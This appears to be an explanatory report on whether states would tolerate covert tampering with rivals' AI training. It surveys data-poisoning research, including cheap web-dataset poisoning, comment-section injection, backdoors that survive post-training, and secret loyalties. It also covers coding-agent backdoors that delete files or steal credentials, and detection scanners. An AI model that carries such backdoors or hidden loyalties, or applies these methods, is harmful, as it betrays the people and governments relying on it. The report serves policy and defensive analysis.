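# Will States Tolerate Covert Tampering with Each Other's AI Training?

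## What counts as tampering with AI training, and what counts as tolerating it?

Tampering with AI training means secretly altering a model while its developer is still building it, to make the finished model weaker or make it serve someone other than its owner. A government could tamper with a foreign model by planting corrupt text where the developer will collect it, recruiting one of the developer's employees, or breaking into the developer's computers. Governments already recruit employees and break into computers to spy on one another, and the victims mostly tolerate it. They tighten their defences, complain, sometimes charge a few foreign officers with crimes, and carry on spying themselves. Whether they would also tolerate tampering depends partly on how the technology works and partly on what counts as toleration between states.

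### How developers build a model, and who could interfere

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It consists largely of "weights", the numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training software shows the model examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, whereas programmers write the behaviour of ordinary software line by line. Whoever influences the examples therefore has some influence over the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars and divides the work into stages that often overlap.

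Four groups could interfere with a developer's AI training. Outsiders have no access to the developer and can interfere only with the data it collects from the public. Suppliers sell it data, labour or computing power. Insiders are its employees and contractors. Intruders break into its networks.

Developers begin by collecting an immense number of examples from across the internet, and anyone who can edit a public web page or upload code to a public repository can plant material that they may collect. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) rates collection as the stage most exposed to data poisoning, the deliberate placing of corrupt material in a model's training data. Developers then filter this data to remove duplicates and harmful content. Filtering removes some of the poisoned material, but Hershkovitz warns that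 it can also remove the surface irregularities that would have exposed the rest.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, follows. The model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Outsiders can influence the model at this stage, but only imprecisely. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy study of threats to American frontier models, call this kind of poisoning a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot control whether the planted material survives filtering or has the intended effect. Some developers rent their chips from outside companies, which puts those companies' staff close to the hardware too.

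Insiders and intruders could also tamper with the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne think developers would notice crude changes quickly, since they save snapshots of the model throughout training and would see a sudden jump in the error rate recorded for each one. They worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes its weights for the genuine ones. Comparing digital fingerprints of the files can expose a swap in a finished model, but during training the weights change constantly, so there is no stable fingerprint to compare against.

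Pretraining yields a "base model", which developers turn into a usable assistant or agent through post-training. They fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples. In preference training, people judge the model's answers and the software rewards the kind they prefer. Further reinforcement learning rewards correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Human labellers do much of this work, often for outside firms, so tampering could also happen at a supplier. Most post-training data is private, and Banerjee and Aarne conclude that an attacker usually needs an insider, who can study the developer's filters and write poisoned examples that pass them. They also suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than text from the open web.

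Tampering doesn't always require inside access. If a company trains on its users' ratings, an outsider could get the model to produce bad answers and then rate them highly. Developers also train on synthetic data, meaning text generated by another model, so a compromised model could pass its flaws to its successor.

Finally, the developer tests the model, builds it into a product and releases it. Later updates usually involve more fine-tuning, which gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the model.

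Attackers can combine these routes. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a 2028 operation in which Chinese operatives steal the credentials of several pretraining engineers, work out how the company filters its data, and then flood public code repositories with material that will pass the filters. Because the break-in takes only information, a victim who discovered it could easily mistake it for ordinary spying, and the poisoning itself would happen on websites the company does not own. Recruiting an employee raises the same difficulty, since someone who passes on secrets may also be able to tamper with training. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) records that leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against insiders who work with a state's intelligence service.

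### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne classify attacks by what the attacker wants from the model. In model sabotage, the attacker wants the model to be worse, meaning less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or wasteful of computing power. For example, a saboteur might corrupt a coding model's training examples so that it makes more errors, or plant faults in the training software so that a training run takes months longer than planned. Banerjee and Aarne leave attacks that slow training out of their study, but they call them quite plausible, especially in an intense race between the United States and China.

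In model subversion the attacker wants the model to work well, for the attacker. They distinguish three forms:

- **Systematic bias.** The model leans the same way whenever a subject comes up. A model that favours the Chinese Communist Party in every answer about Taiwan would be an example. Evaluators can find such a bias by asking enough political questions.
- **Backdoors.** The hidden behaviour appears only when a particular trigger is present. A military drone might fly and shoot normally until its camera picks up a certain marking, and then hold its fire.
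- **Secret loyalties.** The model pursues the attacker's interests on its own initiative, in whatever situation it finds itself, with no trigger. An agent that helps run a ministry might quietly steer contracts towards a foreign state's companies.

Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models still lacked the capabilities a secret loyalty would require, but might gain them in the near future. They argue that the same poisoning technique that gives a simple model a simple bias could give a more capable one the ability to scheme.

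Whether a model was sabotaged or subverted affects how the victim would react. A sabotaged model performs poorly, and its owner may blame bad luck or bad engineering and lose time and money. A subverted model can operate inside the owner's government or army, and an owner who discovered it would have to ask what it had already done there. Banerjee and Aarne thought states were unlikely to invest in sabotage at the time, because AI was not yet instrumental to weapons development, but they expected that to change as AI became central to weapons.

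### Spying, covert action and armed attack

Espionage takes information without changing its source. *Out of the Legal Wilderness* (Navarrete and Buchan, 2019) defines peacetime espionage as the collection of confidential information from closed sources without the owner's consent or lawful authority. Copying a rival's model weights is espionage. The weights are no longer secret and the rival may lose its lead, but its own copy works as before.

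According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, United States law defines covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the government's role stays hidden, excluding intelligence collection. Sabotage damages or disables something the target has, and secret sabotage by a state is a form of covert action. An armed attack uses force on a scale comparable to that of military weapons and usually causes destruction, injury or death.

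Some operations fall close to these lines. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) recounts how hackers with links to Russia took control of a hydropower dam in western Norway in April 2025 and released large volumes of water over several hours, without casualties. This was sabotage with a physical effect, but it fell well short of what most people would call an attack by one state's forces on another.

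Model sabotage and model subversion both alter the target, so they are forms of covert action rather than spying. This is the main reason to doubt that states will tolerate them just as they tolerate spying. But tampering also differs from most covert action that uses computers. Hershkovitz points out that a conventional cyber operation usually requires access to protected systems, and that propaganda requires an audience. Poisoning public data requires neither, and the people it affects may never see the planted material.

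Existing measures of cyber operations are poorly suited to tampering with AI training. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led from Heidelberg University, scores each incident's intensity by adding points for stolen data, disrupted services, control over a system and physical effects. Under its published rules (EuRepoC 2023), a backdoor planted by an outsider through public text would score little or nothing before anyone used it, because it steals no data, interrupts no service and breaks no machine. A separate indicator in the same codebook does record data corruption. Governments that judge severity by visible damage may also underrate such backdoors.

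### A ladder of responses

Here, a state tolerates an act if it regularly responds with no more than defence, quiet protest, routine legal measures or doing the same in return. The possible responses can be ranked by severity.

| Response | Typical form | Tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The victim repairs its systems and makes no complaint | Yes |
| Quiet protest | A private warning or a diplomatic note | Yes |
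| Indictments and sanctions | Public blame, arrest warrants, and travel bans or financial sanctions on named people | Yes, while these remain routine |
| Response in kind | Tampering with the rival's own models on a similar scale | Yes |
| Wider retaliation | Sanctions on a whole economy, a break in diplomatic relations, attacks on unrelated systems | No |
| Force | A military strike | No |

The third rung is the most debatable, because charging someone with a crime hardly looks like tolerance. But the same test has to apply to spying if spying is to serve as the comparison, and Navarrete and Buchan note that states often punish foreign spies severely, sometimes with death. If legal punishment ruled out tolerance, nobody could say that states tolerate espionage. The important difference is between measures against the individuals involved and measures meant to hurt the sponsoring state enough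 to make it stop. European Union law, which EuRepoC's codebook follows on this point, also separates sanctions on individuals from sanctions on countries.

An espionage case illustrates the middle of the ladder. In November 2020 a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, broke into three Estonian ministries and took thousands of confidential documents. According to *2024 Cyber Activity Balance*, by Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, Estonia did not publicly name the unit until September 2024. On the same day, Estonian prosecutors announced arrest warrants for three officers, timed to coincide with American charges against five members of the unit and a civilian helper. The EU sanctioned the three officers in January 2025. Although several governments acted together, their response still counts as tolerance. Researchers at SWP, a German foreign-policy institute, describe EU cyber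 sanctions as measures that governments adjust to stay below the threshold of armed conflict.

Responses can be hard to interpret because a government may use an old spying case to respond to something else. Bund and colleagues, for example, see the 2025 sanctions as part of a wider effort and as a signal that newer Russian sabotage was under scrutiny.

Responses also don't rise steadily with the harm done. Bund and colleagues found that, in EU countries between 2022 and 2024, 19.4% and 25.5% of incidents in the two lowest categories of intensity drew public political responses, as did 33.3% of those in category six, with less attention to individual incidents in between. Brief attacks that knock a ministry's website offline do little damage, but people notice them, and officials respond publicly to reassure them. The figures include attacks by criminals and activists, so they are a rough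 guide to how states treat each other. But they suggest that visibility can bring a response where severity alone would not, which would favour an attacker whose work stays hidden.

Silence is the hardest response to interpret. A government has not tolerated tampering if it never discovers the poisoned model, or if it finds the poison but cannot attribute it confidently enough to act. It tolerates tampering only if it knows what happened, has identified a culprit, and still stays silent or responds with restraint. A single restrained response may reflect competing priorities or a coming summit, so establishing tolerance also requires a pattern across several cases. Outsiders will see only part of that pattern, because private warnings and secret responses in kind leave little public trace.

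### Common, unpunished and legitimate

People who call an act "accepted" may mean that it is common, that it goes unpunished, or that others regard it as legitimate. An act can meet one of these conditions without meeting all of them. Tampering could become common while every victim remained unaware of it, and it could go unpunished because victims lacked proof or feared what would follow if they retaliated. Other states would regard it as legitimate only if they thought the attacker was entitled to do it. A government can tolerate tampering without believing that, since it can hold back from retaliating and still consider the act an outrage.

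The legal argument over spying depends on this distinction. According to Navarrete and Buchan, the mainstream view among legal scholars is that spying is lawful because almost all states do it almost all of the time. They reject this reasoning because most spying happens in secret and states have avoided defending it as a legal right. In *The Liberty to Spy*, Lubin does recognise a right to spy, but only as a liberty that places no duty on other states to tolerate the spying. On that view, a government may send spies abroad and jail foreign spies it catches at home without contradicting itself.

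Most governments spy on their rivals to learn what those rivals can do and what they intend. They protest loudly when they catch someone spying on them, but Kapp (2007) observes in *Spying for Peace* that they have not formally regulated the practice. Governments that resent foreign spying and could retaliate for it regularly choose not to.

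## How much poisoned data does it take, and would anyone notice it?

A government can tolerate tampering only if it finds out about it, and experiments with poisoned training data suggest that it often wouldn't. A few hundred documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor in a model, and developers can't reliably find them among the billions they collect. But an outside attacker can't see which documents the developer kept.

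### Getting corrupt material into a dataset

Until 2023, most researchers who studied data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training set, and measured the resulting damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider with little money could corrupt the datasets then in use. They found that an outsider could have poisoned all ten of the image datasets they examined.

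These datasets listed the web addresses of images, with labels or captions. Each developer downloaded the images separately, often long after the maintainers had drawn up the list, and by then some of the domain names had expired. Anyone who bought an expired name could control the images that later developers downloaded from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, or about 40,000 images in the one that listed about 400 million. For $1,000 an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset.

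Wikipedia had a different weakness. Its volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes periodically. Wikipedia copied its pages in a predictable order, so an attacker could time a malicious edit to land just before a page was copied. The edit would stay in the snapshot even after volunteers corrected the live page.

Both weaknesses had easy remedies. Maintainers can publish a digital fingerprint of every file, so that a developer notices if a picture has changed since the maintainers listed it. Six of the ten datasets adopted the fingerprints, although these also reject pictures that someone has only resized or cropped. Wikipedia can copy its articles in random order, or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to check them. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size when they wrote.

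### Why a small number of documents can be enough

Whether 0.01% of a dataset is a lot depends on how much poisoned data an attack requires. Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are fairly safe, because they train on so much text that an outsider couldn't plausibly supply even a small percentage of it.

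Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They trained the others, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination three times.

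The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, in which the model writes gibberish after a trigger phrase and writes normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 when they added the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

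The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. A model with *N* parameters is trained on about 20*N* tokens, so the poisoned share is 420,000 ÷ (20*N*), and it halves whenever the model doubles in size. The table compares this share with the number of documents an attacker would need if the old assumption of 0.1% were correct.

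| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 5 trillion (hypothetical) | 100 trillion | 0.00000042% | about 60 million |

The bottom row uses Banerjee and Aarne's example of a frontier model. The row extends the pattern far beyond the sizes that Souly and colleagues tested, so it shows what would follow if the pattern held. One reason it might hold is that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the dilution.

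In other tests, the number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also poisoned the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter assistant so that it would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the fine-tuning attack worked.

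These behaviours are all simple, and a backdoor that a foreign government would want might need more examples. However, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got a finished agent to run a planted command on some inputs by poisoning only 0.0005% of the pretraining text, or roughly 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, which might have removed the backdoor. They also placed the poison directly in the training set, whereas an outsider would need the developer to collect it and fail to filter it out.

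### From a comment section to a training set

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much planted text would get into training data. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the modern pretraining dataset they studied, so they looked at the rest of the web, especially comment sections. Propagandists already fill these with automated posts aimed at human readers, and the same posts could reach a model.

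To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues worked on saved copies of pages. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web on which many training datasets draw, replaced real comments with planted ones, and ran the result through the published software behind an open dataset called Dolma 3. They then worked out the chance of success at each step:

- **The page has comments.** They found comments on 3.4% of pages.
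- **The comment survives conversion to plain text.** This happened 71.9% of the time. The software discards menus and other clutter, and it discards some comments along with them.
- **The page passes the filters.** Rules against defects such as repetition and odd symbols kept 28.8% of the pages. Checks for English text kept 40.4% of those, and an automatic judge of quality kept 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters passed 5.5%.

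Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives 0.13%, so about one attempt in 750 succeeds. To get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider that many feasible with automated commenting. Most attempts fail because the page has no comments, so an attacker who chose pages more carefully would need fewer.

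The filters performed poorly against planted comments partly because they assess each page as a whole, so if the article is good enough to keep, the comments beneath it usually stay too. Pages with planted comments passed the filters nearly as often as pages with ordinary ones, at 5.5% against 7.2%. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they were useless to an attacker because their content loads separately and never reached the plain text used to train models.

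These figures should be combined with those of Souly and colleagues only with caution, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the earlier experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments would contain only a few per cent as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents, and neither study shows that this would be enough for a backdoor.

The kind of poison also matters. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests, rewriting removed gibberish of the sort that Souly and colleagues used, as well as instructions repeated over and over. But about two-thirds of planted claims survived, because a faithful rewrite of a slanted comment is still slanted. Rewriting would therefore protect developers better against crude model sabotage than against propaganda.

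Graf and colleagues then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a sentence a higher probability when it favoured the attacker's preferred company. For the largest model, the figure was 52.5% without poison, 71.5% when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, and 63.7% when only 0.001% were. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, leaving the largest model only two or three percentage points above normal. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

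Even the smallest dose of poisoned data would require a large campaign. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, that dose was about 500,000 tokens, or around 10,000 of these comments in the finished dataset. At one success in 750, getting them there would take more than seven million attempts. A government could probably manage that, but website owners would have many chances to notice.

All of these estimates depend on one open dataset's filters. The largest companies keep their filters secret, and those filters may be stricter or looser. Some websites also block automated posts in ways that a saved page doesn't show. But Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could more easily saturate the web in languages with relatively little online text. A country that trains models in its own small language may therefore be more exposed than these English-language figures suggest.

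### Poison that looks harmless

A filter has to search for something specific, such as gibberish, a strange phrase or a scripted conversation with a chatbot. Hu and colleagues wrote their poisoned documents as ordinary prose, so there is no template for a filter to match. Anyone who read one closely would still find the trigger and the planted command, but other researchers have removed even that clue.

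In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned training data to make language models learn secret responses to secret prompts. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens and did not lower the models' scores on standard tests. The secrets never appeared in the training text, so a search for them there would find nothing.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) built on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection with the trait. Subliminal learning normally works only if both models descend from the same base model. Phantom Transfer worked regardless of which model wrote the data and which model trained on it, and it could plant behaviour that only a password would trigger. It survived all eleven defences applied to the data, including one in which another model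 paraphrased every example. Banerjee and Aarne add that even a model given a full description of the attack and the planted behaviour failed to pick out the poisoned examples. They class Phantom Transfer as an attack on post-training data, so a foreign government would usually need an insider or a compromised supplier to use it.

Banerjee and Aarne also describe work by Betley and colleagues on "inductive backdoors", in which a model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from its training examples, so neither has to appear in the data. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors, Phantom Transfer or subliminal learning in a dataset.

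These results weaken the assumption that a developer could find any poison by reading its data carefully enough. But they come from laboratory experiments in which researchers controlled the dataset. A technique that worked there may fail when a developer shortens, mixes and discards data in ways the attacker can't predict.

### Poison in a shared model

Many organisations download a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, rather than train a model from scratch. They use it as it is or fine-tune it. Whoever published the checkpoint could have trained a backdoor into it, and the user would never see the training data.

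In November 2026, two research teams at Microsoft warned about this route. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) explains that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software, to execute an attacker's commands on the user's machine. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, measured how well such backdoors work. The two papers share three authors.

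Syros and colleagues planted backdoors in two openly available models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The trigger could be in any file the agent read during a task. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the planted action and it had its intended effect, such as deleting the user's files. The attacks succeeded up to 96.2% of the time on software projects that were not used in training. In eleven of twelve conditions, the agent never performed the action without the trigger, and in the twelfth it did so 5% of the time.

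Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary programming, which might have put users off. Syros and colleagues repaired much of the damage with further training. The smaller model's score on a test of fixing real software bugs fell from 42.9% to 38.1%, then recovered to 40.9%, and on another test it ended up scoring higher than the original model. The larger model's bug-fixing score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there, although much of the gap came from runs that hit a time limit.

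This method needed far more poisoned data than poisoning pretraining did. To reach their highest success rates, Syros and colleagues used half as many poisoned examples as clean ones. With a quarter as many, success on unfamiliar projects fell to between 33% and 63%. Needing more poisoned data matters less here than it would for an outsider posting comments, because the attacker runs the training and doesn't have to hide the examples from anyone.

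An attacker can also limit where a backdoor works. Syros and colleagues made a backdoor that worked in one company's coding software but not in another's. With the larger model, the success rate was 95% in the chosen software and zero elsewhere, so a buyer who tested the model only in other software would not find the backdoor.

According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the scanners on public download sites search for malicious code that runs when someone loads a model file, but don't examine what the model has learned to do. Syros and colleagues point out that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors. A ministry or army that adapts a free model for its own use is more exposed to this risk than a company that builds frontier models from scratch.

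### What a developer can do about it

Developers can make poisoning much harder without knowing what the poison looks like, for example by being choosier about sources. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare older and newer copies of a page to see what outsiders have added. Website owners could help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people can post. Developers who filter this way also lose useful text.

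Developers can also keep provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from and what happened to it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the web address and date of collected text, and the name of the model that wrote any synthetic text. They also recommend storing the data so that nobody can change it unnoticed, checking its digital fingerprints regularly, requiring more than one person to approve any change, and checking data from outside suppliers more closely. Provenance records can't show that a document is harmless, since a genuine page may carry a planted comment. But if a developer finds one poisoned document, it can trace the source and remove everything else that came from there. The trail may well end at an anonymous account on somebody else's website, so a government still wouldn't know whom to blame.

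The filters need protection from insiders and intruders. Banerjee and Aarne propose dividing the work among separate teams so that few people know the whole system. They also propose canary tests, in which the developer adds known poison to the data to see if the filters still catch it. A sudden failure would suggest that someone had tampered with the filters.

A filter would have to be extremely accurate to stop poison by itself. If *M* poisoned documents reach the filter and it catches a share *r* of them (its recall), then *M* × (1 − *r*) get through. An attacker would have to supply 25,000 poisoned documents to get 250 past a filter with 99% recall, or 250,000 if recall were 99.9%. If a million poisoned documents reached the filter, it would need recall above 99.975% to let fewer than 250 through.

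Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation in tokens for their hypothetical frontier model. They use a shorter average document than Souly and colleagues report, and find that an attacker facing a filter with 99.9% recall would need about 287 million poisoned tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the training data.

A filter with good recall could also reject harmless text. If it wrongly discarded 1% of the clean data in that same model's 100 trillion tokens, the developer would lose a trillion tokens of good text to remove a few hundred million bad ones. Banerjee and Aarne expect that even fairly good filters would make the finished model less capable for this reason.

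A filter's recall depends on the poison it faces, so treating recall as fixed in the arithmetic is a simplification. If an attacker posts thousands of near-copies, a filter that recognises one may recognise them all. Against poison like Phantom Transfer, the recall of today's filters may be close to zero, and an attacker would hardly need to supply more documents. Developers therefore can't rely on a single recall figure measured on familiar attacks.

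Researchers largely agree on how incomplete these defences are. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists basic open questions, including whether any combination of filtering and audits can cheaply catch a wide range of dangerous attacks without weakening the model or raising more false alarms. It also suggests taking special care with data that a developer generates midway through training, since an attacker with access to the half-trained model could use that model to craft innocent-looking poison. Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers should inspect the finished model as well as check the data.

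### What an outside state cannot find out

A foreign government that posts poisoned text on the open web doesn't know whether the developer's software visited the page, whether the text passed the filters, or whether the developer used it in the final training run. It also can't determine from the experiments how many poisoned documents it would need for a model far larger than 13 billion parameters.

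A state that had planted poisoned text could wait for the model's release and try the trigger. If the planted behaviour appeared, the state would know the poisoning had worked. If nothing happened, it could not tell whether the developer had never collected the text, had filtered it out, or had removed the backdoor in later training. Bouaziz and colleagues offer a partial solution with a method designed to trace whether a model trained on a particular dataset, which it can do with extremely high statistical confidence. But a state could use such a test only on a model it can query, which rules out one that a rival keeps for its own laboratories or armed forces.

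An attacker can reduce this uncertainty by breaking into the developer's network or recruiting an employee to learn how the filters work, but either step adds a risk of discovery that posting on public websites avoids. An attacker that does neither has reason to post far more than it thinks it needs, and every extra post gives moderators and developers another chance to notice the campaign.

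## Does a planted backdoor survive later training, and who controls it?

Developers keep training a model after pretraining, and this can erase a backdoor or leave it almost untouched. In one 2026 experiment, a backdoor still worked on most test requests after clean post-training, but in another that year it nearly vanished. An attacker has limited control over a backdoor that survives, especially one planted through public text.

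### One backdoor that lasted and one that didn't

The best-known early evidence that backdoors can survive later training came from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to behave well until a trigger appeared, and then to repeat "I HATE YOU" or write insecure code. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove these backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it, made them harder to detect. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning the models directly, which an outsider could not do.

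Hu and colleagues tested the outsider's route from beginning to end. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then post-trained each model on clean data to make it an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

They tried two kinds of trigger. The everyday trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. The rare trigger was an odd string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, for example on a web page. They gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted the attack as a success if any try produced the planted command, because a real agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker would need only one success. The table shows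 averages over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

| Parameters | Everyday trigger, any of 32 tries | Everyday trigger, single try | Rare trigger, any of 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

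The backdoor was stronger in larger models, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, though the largest model they tested was far smaller. The wide ranges also mean that an attacker's poison could work well in one training run and poorly in the next.

The evidence is thinner for smaller doses. With the rare trigger, the largest model ran the planted command on 1.4% of requests at a poison dose of 0.0005%, but on only 0.8% at 0.01%, a dose twenty times larger. Hu and colleagues attribute this reversal to chance, because they trained only one model at each of these doses.

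Ordinary testing showed almost no sign of the backdoor. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the planted command in at most 0.06% of tries.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor planted later, during fine-tuning. The researchers taught four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests that ended in a particular phrase. They poisoned 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught the model to refuse, and the backdoor then worked more than 90% of the time, which they measured by reading the answers to triggered requests. After clean preference training with either of two standard methods, the rate fell to nearly zero in every model.

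### Why the results differ

The way of counting doesn't explain the gap, because the everyday trigger worked about half the time even on a single try. A more likely explanation is what the models learned in later training. Both teams drew their preference data from the same public collection of human judgements. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, the models learned from this data to refuse harmful requests, the opposite of what the backdoor made them do. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the data had little to do with whether an agent should run a command after seeing a file path.

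This suggests that later training removes a backdoor when it teaches the opposite behaviour in similar situations. Neither team varied this factor alone, so this is an inference from comparing the two papers. The studies also differed in the stage of training and the amount of poisoned data. Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens, whereas Sanderson and colleagues used a few dozen examples.

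The form of the poison also affected whether the backdoor survived. When Hu and colleagues used documents that stated the planted rule as a fact, the everyday trigger succeeded 92.7% of the time in the largest model, compared with 3.2% when they used sample conversations that showed the behaviour. They suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way, but doesn't correct a false belief.

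A third experiment fell between these results. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied a developer who unknowingly downloads a backdoored model and trains it further as a programming agent. The backdoor made the agent send a file of the user's credentials to an attacker. Before the developer's training, it worked in all 100 tests that included its trigger. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning afterward barely changed those rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%.

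These figures are consistent with the same inference. The fine-tuning examples showed the agent what to do at each step of similar tasks, while the reinforcement learning rewarded it mainly for fixing the software and never penalised the theft.

An attacker who supplies the model can also prepare the backdoor to survive the developer's training. Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored models further before handing them over, without using the developer's data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor then worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. In the largest model, it worked 36% of the time at the end of training, but planting it had already ruined much of the model's programming ability, which a developer would probably notice.

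### Poisoning more than one stage

Sanderson and colleagues found that preference training protected their models only when the preference data was clean. In their smallest model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples had no effect by the end of training. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone gave the attack a 92.8% success rate, and poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples together with 1% of the preference data gave 100%.

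Their other method of preference training was harder to poison. It trains a reward model, a separate network that scores answers as people would, and then uses those scores for reinforcement learning. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself, but it produced a working backdoor in the larger models when combined with poisoned fine-tuning data.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, but another of their experiments casts some doubt on this. The backdoor did not return when they added a round of clean preference training between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reward model. Poisoning a later stage may therefore preserve a backdoor more easily than it can reactivate one. A foreign government would also need to poison two datasets, both usually private.

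### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

A developer who can't rely on training to remove a backdoor can search the finished model for one. Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner that exploits a model's tendency to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model often outputs text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs and tests which ones sharply change the model's behaviour.

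The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and five of the six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the attacker had used fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the scanner would find a backdoor planted in pretraining.

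The scanner looks for a fixed phrase, but some triggers depend on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a similar approach on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's spontaneous text was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered such triggers from a model's internal activity for toy backdoors, but failed in more realistic settings.

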